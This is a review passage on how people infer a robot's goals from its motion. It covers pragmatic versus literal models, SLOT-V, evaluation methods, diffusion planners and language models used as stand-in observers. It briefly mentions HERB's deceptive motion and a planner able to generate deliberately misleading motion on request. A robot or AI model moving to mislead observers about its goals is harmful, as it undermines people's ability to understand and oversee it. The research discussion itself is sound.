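
### A better predictor can infer worse

Milli and Dragan gave the pragmatic robot a new model of its teachers that mixed pedagogic and literal moves. It predicted people's behaviour far better than the old model, but the robot's inferences did not improve. They point out that a model can be better at predicting behaviour from goals and still be worse at inferring goals from behaviour.

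They prove this with an example of nine recorded actions. Some of the actors had goal A and some had goal B, and there were three possible movements:

| | Movement 1 | Movement 2 | Movement 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times recorded with goal A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Times recorded with goal B | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Accurate model's probabilities for goal B | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Inaccurate model's probabilities for goal B | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

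Both models give the correct probabilities for goal A. The accurate model also matches the frequencies for goal B and makes the nine movements four times as probable as the inaccurate model does. The only movement that leaves the goal in doubt is movement 2. After seeing it, the accurate model gives each goal a probability of 1/2, while the inaccurate one gives goal B a probability of 2/3. Goal B was in fact the goal in two of these three cases, so the inaccurate model infers better. It gives the nine true goals a joint probability of 0.148, against 0.125 for the accurate one. (The paper prints an exponent of 3 in this calculation where the data give 2. With the printed exponent, the example would fail.)

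The inaccurate model does better because two errors cancel out. Both models start with equal probabilities for the goals, although six of the nine actions were for goal B. The inaccurate model also overestimates how often goal B leads to movement 2, which happens to correct for the wrong starting probabilities.

This can't explain the tile experiment, where each reward function occurred equally often. The mixed model may have predicted people's moves better there because it captured habits unrelated to which tiles are safe.

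### What a person cannot tell a literal robot

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows that a person may be unable to correct a literal robot even by doing exactly the right thing, a weakness that an average can hide.

In the grass example, let b be the probability that the literal robot initially gives to "off limits". After it sees the walker take the pavement, that probability rises to 2b ÷ (1 + b). If b is below 1/3, the new probability is still below 1/2, so the robot still gives the grass a better than even chance of being fine. For example, if b is 1/4, it rises only to 0.40. The walker has no clearer way to show that the grass is off limits than staying on the pavement.

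Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this limit an inference ceiling and derive the same formula for a person and a robot who build a shape from blocks. The first of two possible shapes needs the next block on the side, while the second allows it on the side or on top. If the robot is confident enough that the person wants the second shape, she cannot stop it from building that shape, wherever she puts her block. A pragmatic robot takes a block on the side as a sign that she wants the first shape, since she could otherwise have put it on top.

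They argue that pragmatic robots are therefore easier to correct, even if their model of the person is inaccurate. But a robot that responds more strongly to signals also responds more strongly to behaviour that isn't meant as a signal. Someone who wants the second shape and puts her block on the side without thinking about the robot could end up with the wrong shape. So the argument for a pragmatic robot is strongest when people know that it will interpret their actions as signals.

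Artificial teachers can be programmed to signal the goal of a demonstration. In *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (2022), a pragmatic learner with this kind of pedagogic teacher mastered all its goals twice as fast as a literal learner whose teacher was not programmed to signal.

### When the robot is the actor

Milli and Dragan apply their theorem to robots that learn from people, not to legible motion. But the proof does not depend on which player is human, so we can swap the roles. The robot is now the actor, and decides whether to signal without knowing whether the person watching is literal or pragmatic.

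Under the theorem's assumptions, the robot should signal whether the observer is literal or pragmatic. If she is literal, the second step of the proof shows that a robot that signals does at least as well as one that doesn't. If she is pragmatic, signalling leads to the best of the four pairings and not signalling leads to the worst.

The assumptions are harder to meet in this direction. The robot's signals have to help the real literal observer, but the robot plans them for the observer in its model. If that model is wrong, the second step of the proof can fail, as when the model left out a third bottle and the bend misled the real observer. A pragmatic person also has to expect the signals that this particular robot gives, but people's expectations can differ a lot, as they did for HERB's motion.

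A person who has learned to expect signals may also read too much into an ordinary reach. Suppose three bottles stand at (−3, 10), (0, 10) and (3, 10). The robot usually swings out through (2, 2) to reach the right bottle and through (−2, 2) to reach the left one, and it goes straight ahead for the middle one. Today it reaches straight for the right bottle, perhaps because an obstacle leaves no room to swing, and its hand passes through (0.6, 2). This person might judge how likely each bottle is to be the goal by how far the hand is from where she would expect it for that bottle. The table assumes that her probabilities fall exponentially with this distance.

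| | Left bottle | Middle bottle | Right bottle (true goal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal observer | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Observer who expects a swing | 0.09 | 0.63 | 0.28 |

The literal observer slightly favours the right-hand bottle. The observer who expects a swing thinks the robot is probably going for the middle one, because it would have swung out for the right-hand one. A robot that signals only on some days could therefore be harder to understand than one that never signals.

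### Whether people expect signals

People do draw conclusions from what a helpful person could have done but didn't. Ying, Van Uitert and colleagues (2026), in *Pragmatic Reasoning in Design*, told 50 people that another person had arranged a simulated room to help them, then asked which doors the keys in the room would open. In one room, a key lay in a tray equally far from both doors. A literal observer would give each door a probability of 0.50, but people favoured the second door, because a helpful designer could have put a key for the first door in a tray closer to it. The observer in the bottle example makes the same kind of inference.

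These people knew that someone was trying to help them. In their 2018 study, Ho and colleagues tested how much such knowledge matters by showing the tile demonstrations to new people. Each person watched one demonstration and judged which colours were safe. The researchers told half of them that the demonstrator was trying to show them which colours were safe, whether or not this was true.

People judged more accurately when the demonstrator really had been showing the task (p < .001). Being told to expect this also helped, but much less (p < .05). The effects are odds ratios of 1.5 and 1.14 from a logistic regression, although the papers describe them as increases in accuracy by those factors. For someone who would otherwise be right 75 percent of the time, they would raise accuracy to about 82 and 77 percent, respectively.

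The researchers found no sign that people did worse when they wrongly expected a signal. The effect of the instruction did not differ significantly between the two kinds of demonstration (p = .52), though the study could have missed a small difference. The instruction also raised people's confidence by 3.57 points out of 100, about as much as real showing did (3.34), and this increase did not differ significantly between the two kinds of demonstration either. A false expectation may therefore make people surer of their answers without making the answers much worse.

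The 2020 paper adds an experiment in which 320 people had to infer whether certain tiles made a marker jump often or rarely. Real showing more than doubled the odds of a correct answer, but the instruction had no effect (p = .90). Ho and colleagues suggest that this task, with only two possible answers, left little room for interpretation.

An explicit cue can matter more to young children. Ho and colleagues describe a study by Butler and Markman in which an adult put a magnetic block on some paperclips while tidying up. Four-year-olds then received similar blocks that were not magnetic. They tried harder to pick up paperclips with these blocks if the adult had said "Look, watch this" before placing the magnetic one. Without these words, it made no detectable difference whether the adult seemed to place the block deliberately or drop it by accident.

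Without a cue, people have to judge from the movement itself whether it is meant to communicate. Royka, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *People infer communicative action through an expectation for efficient communication*, showed people a moving point that represented someone walking, and asked whether the walker was trying to communicate with an observer overhead. The further a path departed from the shortest route, the more communicative it seemed (r = 0.80), and repetition strengthened the impression. When borders in the scene gave the walker another reason to take the same paths, the average rating fell from 4.64 to 2.99 out of 7.

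This suggests that most people will interpret a slight bend literally, especially if they can see an obstacle that might explain it. Strong or repeated exaggeration is more likely to look like a signal. Working together may also change what people expect. According to *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children’s Imitation*, infants stop expecting each person to move efficiently when two people work towards a shared goal.

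The evidence from robots is more limited. Some people do see intent in a robot's detours, as the game with HERB's deceptive motion showed. *That and There* (Alikhani, Khalid and colleagues, 2019) studied how people interpret a simulated robot arm that points during pick-and-place tasks. People interpreted pointing at an object more flexibly than pointing at a location, which required a more deliberate gesture. But pointing is an overt signal, so the study does not show how people interpret a reach that may or may not be one.

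The design that Ho and colleagues used for the tile demonstrations would also work for reaching. People could watch either legible or efficient reaches, and the researchers could tell half of each group that the robot was trying to show its goal. If expecting signals makes people misread ordinary motion, those told this should identify the goal of efficient reaches less accurately than those who weren't.

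## Learning the observer model from people's judgements

A designer may not know whether people will read a robot's motion literally or as a signal. The designer can show people many motions, ask which goal they infer from each, and fit a model to their answers. This avoids having to assume a cost function like the one that failed to predict what people expected of HERB. In *SLOT-V*, Wallkötter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022) developed a method for this but tested it only on simulated observers.

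### A value for every point on the path

SLOT-V learns from motions labelled with the share of observers who pick each candidate goal after watching the motion. If 80 people watch an arm reach for one of two cubes and 60 of them name the red one, the label is 0.75 for red and 0.25 for blue. Researchers who test a planner with people usually collect such answers anyway.

From these labels, a neural network learns a value function, V. Its input is the position of the robot's hand relative to one goal. Its output is a number, which is higher the more strongly that position suggests that goal. The model adds up these values along the path, once for each candidate goal G, and turns the totals into probabilities:

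score(G) = Σ V(hand position − position of G)

P(G | motion) = exp(score(G)) ÷ (sum of exp(score) over all candidate goals)

Training adjusts the network until these probabilities come close to the labels. A planner can then keep the network fixed and shift the points of a path to raise the probability of the true goal, as Dragan and Srinivasa's planner does with its hand-written score. Wallkötter and colleagues tested how well the model predicts labels, but did not plan paths with it or test whether it leads to clearer motion.

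Because V evaluates one goal at a time and measures positions from that goal, the same network works for any number of goals in any arrangement. But V doesn't receive the positions of the other objects, so it can't represent an observer who expects the hand to keep clear of them, as some people did with HERB. V also doesn't receive the time. It can still learn to give early movement more weight, but only because early points tend to lie farther from the goals.

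### Simulated observers in place of people

Four existing legibility formulas supplied all the labels in place of human observers. One was Dragan and Srinivasa's legibility score, and another was the version that projects the path onto the observer's view. The other two, EffDist and FastApp, use the hand's distance from the goals.

The researchers generated 100,000 random motions of a simulated arm in 250 scenes with two, three, five or six cubes. They trained separate networks for each formula and tested them on motions not used in training. The table shows the networks' accuracy, which is presumably how often the network and the formula favoured the same goal.

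| Simulated observer | Known scenes | New cube positions | Four or eight cubes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dragan and Srinivasa's score | 93.8% | 89.5% | 92.2% |
| The same score from a viewpoint | 91.0% | 87.5% | 89.3% |
| EffDist | 100% | 100% | 99.6% |
| FastApp | 97.2% | 97.2% | 95.4% |

The model therefore works well in new scenes. For comparison, the researchers adapted T-REX, an inverse reinforcement learning method that learns from pairs of motions ranked by legibility. It scored between 75 and 88 percent on the same tests.

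The study did not test whether the model works for new observers, because it trained and tested each network on the same formula. The HERB interviews showed that people differ, so a network trained on one group's answers might predict another group's poorly.

SLOT-V also needs a lot of data. It needed about 10,000 different motions to reach 80 percent accuracy on Dragan and Srinivasa's score, and Wallkötter and colleagues acknowledge that people could not label that many by hand. If 80 people judged each motion, that would take 800,000 judgements. Each motion could instead be labelled with a single guess, but such labels are noisier, so the network might need more motions.

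Learning can correct a wrong observer model only if people provide the labels, because a network that perfectly reproduces Dragan and Srinivasa's score also reproduces its mistakes.

### Earlier attempts to learn from people

Some earlier methods did use human data. Wallkötter and colleagues describe one by Busch and colleagues (2017), in which observers guess the robot's goal and the robot learns movements that lead to early, correct guesses. Because the robot learns how to move rather than how observers infer its goal, it usually has to learn again in a new scene. Zhao and colleagues (2020) trained a network on demonstrations to predict which goal an observer would expect from part of a motion, then used its predictions to reward a robot for legible movement. This needs good demonstrations of legible motion, which are hard to get.

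Kebüde, Eteke and colleagues (2018), in *Communicative Cues for Reach-to-Grasp Motions*, studied how people show their intentions. They asked 14 people to reach for one of two bottles 5 centimetres apart. In one condition, the experimenter sat across the table working on a laptop. In the other, he watched, and the participants tried to make their choice clear through movement alone.

When people were trying to communicate, they took longer to reach the bottle (750 milliseconds instead of 650) and opened their hand fully earlier in the movement. They changed their grip in 103 of 224 comparisons, for example by taking the farther bottle from above. But they seldom exaggerated the hand's path, except when one bottle was partly in the way of the other. Two people in the pilot phase, who already knew about the research, did exaggerate a lot.

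The researchers then gave these cues to a simulated arm in the 30-person experiment. The score for each guess was the fraction of the video that had played when the person made it, or 1 if the guess was wrong, so lower scores are better.

| Cues | Usual grip | Changed grip |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.533 | 0.515 |
| Exaggeration | 0.629 | 0.493 |
| Longer duration | 0.504 | 0.460 |
| Longer duration and exaggeration | 0.602 | 0.471 |

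Exaggeration made people's guesses clearly worse when the robot used its usual grip, but made little difference when the grip also changed. The benefit of a longer duration is less certain because the score divides the time of the guess by the length of the video. A slower motion therefore scores better even if people need the same number of seconds to guess. The reported p-values are also too small, because the tests treat each person's repeated answers as independent.

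### Are curved or straight motions clearer?

These results seem to contradict Dragan and colleagues' finding that a curved reach reveals the goal sooner. Kebüde and colleagues review two other studies. One found that straight motions were clearer than curved ones. In the other, Bodden and colleagues (2016) compared the motions from both lines of research and found no single best kind. Simpler motions could be as clear as the curved ones, depending on how humanlike the robot was.

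Part of the conflict comes from the terms. The study that favoured straight motion compared it with two other kinds, which it called simple and curved. According to Kebüde and colleagues, "simple" corresponds to Dragan's predictable motion and "curved" to her legible motion. Straight motion was a third kind, so the study did not simply find predictable motion clearer than legible motion.

Viewpoint may explain the poor result for exaggeration. Kebüde and colleagues note that people watched from a single position on a flat screen, where depth is hard to judge, and that the arm always exaggerated horizontally, away from the other bottle. In one of the three layouts, the bottles stood one behind the other from the viewer's side of the table. A bend toward or away from the viewer is hard to see from there.

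The amount and shape of the bend probably matter too. Kebüde and colleagues copied the cues from one participant's movements, while Dragan and Srinivasa computed their curve for the particular arrangement of goals. A curve can therefore be clearer in one experiment and less clear in another without either result being wrong. An observer model learned from people would need examples of both kinds of curve.

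### When a planner marks its own work

A planner that maximises a legibility score will produce high-scoring motion whether or not the score reflects what people infer. In the worked example, a researcher who used the two-bottle model to grade the path bent through (6, 2) would report an excellent result, but an observer who also considers "something else" would probably decide that neither bottle is the goal.

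Many researchers avoid this problem by asking people. They usually generate one motion with their own method and one with another method, then compare how well people guess the goal. In *A new approach to evaluating legibility* (2022), Wallkötter, Chetouani and Castellano object that this judges a whole method by a single movement between two fixed points. Comparing ten methods in pairs would also take 45 experiments.

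The proposed procedure starts with motions that don't come from any of the methods. People watch part of each motion and guess the goal, and the share of correct guesses is the motion's human baseline. Researchers then calculate each method's score for the same motions and check whether it ranks them as people do. They can reuse people's answers for any number of methods. The procedure was mainly meant to save effort, but it also removes the circularity, because none of the scores being tested is used to choose the motions.

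In the first test, a real arm performed eight hand-designed motions towards three objects. One of these motions was meant to be confusing. The researchers stopped each motion after 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent, and showed the clips to 640 people, about 80 for each motion. They compared the answers with ten scores from six papers. Most correlations were around 0.5 in size. The score by Busch and colleagues had the highest correlation, but it has an unfair advantage because it uses people's guesses. Among the others, a score by Bodden and colleagues based on the direction of the hand's movement did best.

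Correlations of this size mean that the formulas capture part of what makes motion clear but miss a good deal. The correlations are also hard to interpret because people guess better when they have seen more of a motion. All the scores designed as rewards had negative correlations, which the researchers attribute to a penalty that grows with the length of the clip. The best-performing score also adds up a cost along the motion, so its correlation may partly reflect clip length. Comparing only clips stopped at the same stage would avoid this problem.

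The second test used a simulated arm, four cubes and three camera angles. It had 102 participants but only two motions, each stopped halfway. The angle affected how often people guessed correctly, but most scores gave the same value for all three views. Dragan and Srinivasa's score ranked the straight motion above the other, while people found the other clearer. With two motions, however, a score can only get the order right or wrong. The paper also lists this score among the costs, where lower is better, although the score's formula gives a probability, where higher is better, so a sign error could have reversed the ranking.

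A fair test of a legibility score needs many motions, several layouts and viewpoints, and people's judgements. It also needs motions produced by the planner itself, because a score might rank ordinary motions correctly but fail on extreme ones, and a planner that maximises the score will favour motions that the score rates too highly. Wallkötter and colleagues deliberately test only the scores, not the motions a planner produces with them.

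### Diffusion models that adjust how clear a motion is

Several recent methods generate legible motion with diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into realistic motion by training on recorded motions with added noise. Earlier, in *Legible Robot Motion from Conditional Generative Models*, Bronars and Xu (2023) reported that a related kind of model produced motion 76 percent more legible than a standard model's. Their poster listed a direct test of observers' predictions as one of the next steps.

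Bronars and Xu later worked with Cheng on *Legibility Diffuser* (2024), which trained a diffusion model on 200 human demonstrations of a simulated arm reaching for one of two blocks. While removing noise, the model predicts what the robot would do for each block, then pushes the motion towards the prediction for the true goal and away from the other. The push weakens during the reach because a strong push that lasted too long could stop the robot from completing its task.

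The motion scored 1.14, compared with 0.77 for an ordinary diffusion model, on a scale where the most legible demonstration scores 1. The score adds up the hand's distance from the wrong block, giving more weight to early moments. Any movement away from the wrong block therefore raises the score, even if it also leads away from the right block. In the worked example, the hand is 9.4 units from the left bottle at (2, 2) and 12.0 at (6, 2), so the bend that would make an observer suspect "something else" gets the higher score. Bronars and colleagues planned to run a study with people later.

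*Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* presents Legibility Modulator, a planner that can also produce less legible motion on request. Its developers generated varied curved paths and ranked them with a formula that estimates the probability of the true goal from the hand's position. They then converted the ranks to labels from −1 to 1. One diffusion model learned to draw a path for a given label, and a second learned to turn that path into robot movements.

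At label 1, the method matched Legibility Diffuser on the distance measure (3.88 against 3.85 for one block in the 3D task), while an ordinary diffusion model scored 3.05. Legibility also rose steadily with the label, but the researchers measured it with the same formula that had produced the labels, so this shows that the model learned to follow its labels but not that people would find the motion clearer.

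The meaning of the labels is also doubtful. The paper calls motion at −1 the most ambiguous, but the formula gives its worst score to motion that makes the true goal least probable. With two goals, this is motion towards the wrong one, which would mislead people rather than leave them unsure. The paper also calls motion at 0 the most predictable, although 0 is only the middle of the ranking and the formula doesn't measure efficiency.

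*Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* describes a way to switch between legible and efficient motion without retraining the main model. Small additional networks learn from the most legible fifth and the most efficient fifth of the demonstrations. The robot uses the legible style if another goal lies inside an ellipse around the way to its own goal.

In the reaching task, this method scored 0.58 in ambiguous scenes, slightly below Legibility Diffuser's 0.61. In clear scenes it scored 0.74, compared with Legibility Diffuser's 0.43. The combined score rewards distance from the wrong goal when the goals are close together and short paths when they are far apart. The robot uses nearly the same rule to choose its style, so the method should score well. The developers also ran the method on a real arm but did not test what observers inferred.

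None of these generators has had a fair test, because the papers leave studies with people to future work. *Through the Clutter* (2024) had already pointed out that the training labels for SLOT-V and the evaluation of Legibility Diffuser relied on existing measures. It tested a planner based on potential fields in an in-person study with a real robot in a cluttered scene.

Legibility Modulator would be easy to test in a similar way. People could watch the first third of motions generated with different labels, mixed with hand-designed ones, and name a goal or answer "neither". If the labels work, the share of correct answers should rise as the label goes from −1 to 1. Many confident wrong answers at −1 would confirm that −1 stands for misleading motion.

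### Language models as substitute observers

Collecting so many judgements is expensive, so some researchers have tested whether language models such as GPT-4 could stand in for people. *Large Language Models as Zero-Shot Human Models for Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) found that the models performed comparably to purpose-built models of people on three social datasets. In a preliminary experiment with 65 people, a robot that passed utensils did better when it planned with a language model's predictions than when it planned without looking ahead. However, that experiment concerned trust rather than inferring a goal from motion.

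Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human–Robot Interactions?*, compared language models' answers with people's. GPT-4's choices of what a robot should communicate correlated strongly with people's (0.82), as did its judgements of whether behaviour was desirable, intentional or surprising (0.83). But in a third study, which tested whether people judge robots and humans differently, no model matched people's answers well. Models that could process images also failed to identify the essential content of videos, a serious weakness if they are to stand in for people watching a robot move.

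In *Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction*, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) wrote 20 descriptions of robots in five settings. They asked GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 whether a human observer would find the robot's plan legible, predictable, explicable or deliberately ambiguous, and put the same questions to 100 people, 20 for each setting. The language models did very well at first. However, the plan in each description seems to have been an example of the behaviour in question, so a model that always answered yes would also have done well.

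The models' answers then changed when the researchers added details that should not have mattered. In one example, the robot wears a label saying that it is not legible, in print too small for the observer to read. The researchers also showed another 20 people a video of a real robot to check that such details don't affect human observers. Verma and colleagues conclude that the models only seemed to reason about what an observer would think.

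All these results are for models from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The studies also relied mostly on written descriptions, which can reveal what an observer would have to work out from the motion. For example, "The robot steps to the left, towards location 2" nearly states the robot's goal. A better test would give a language model the same unfinished reaches that people see and compare its guesses with theirs at each stage. If they agreed, the model could supply the thousands of labels that SLOT-V needs. Without that comparison, SLOT-V would be learning from another simulated observer whose guesses might not match people's.
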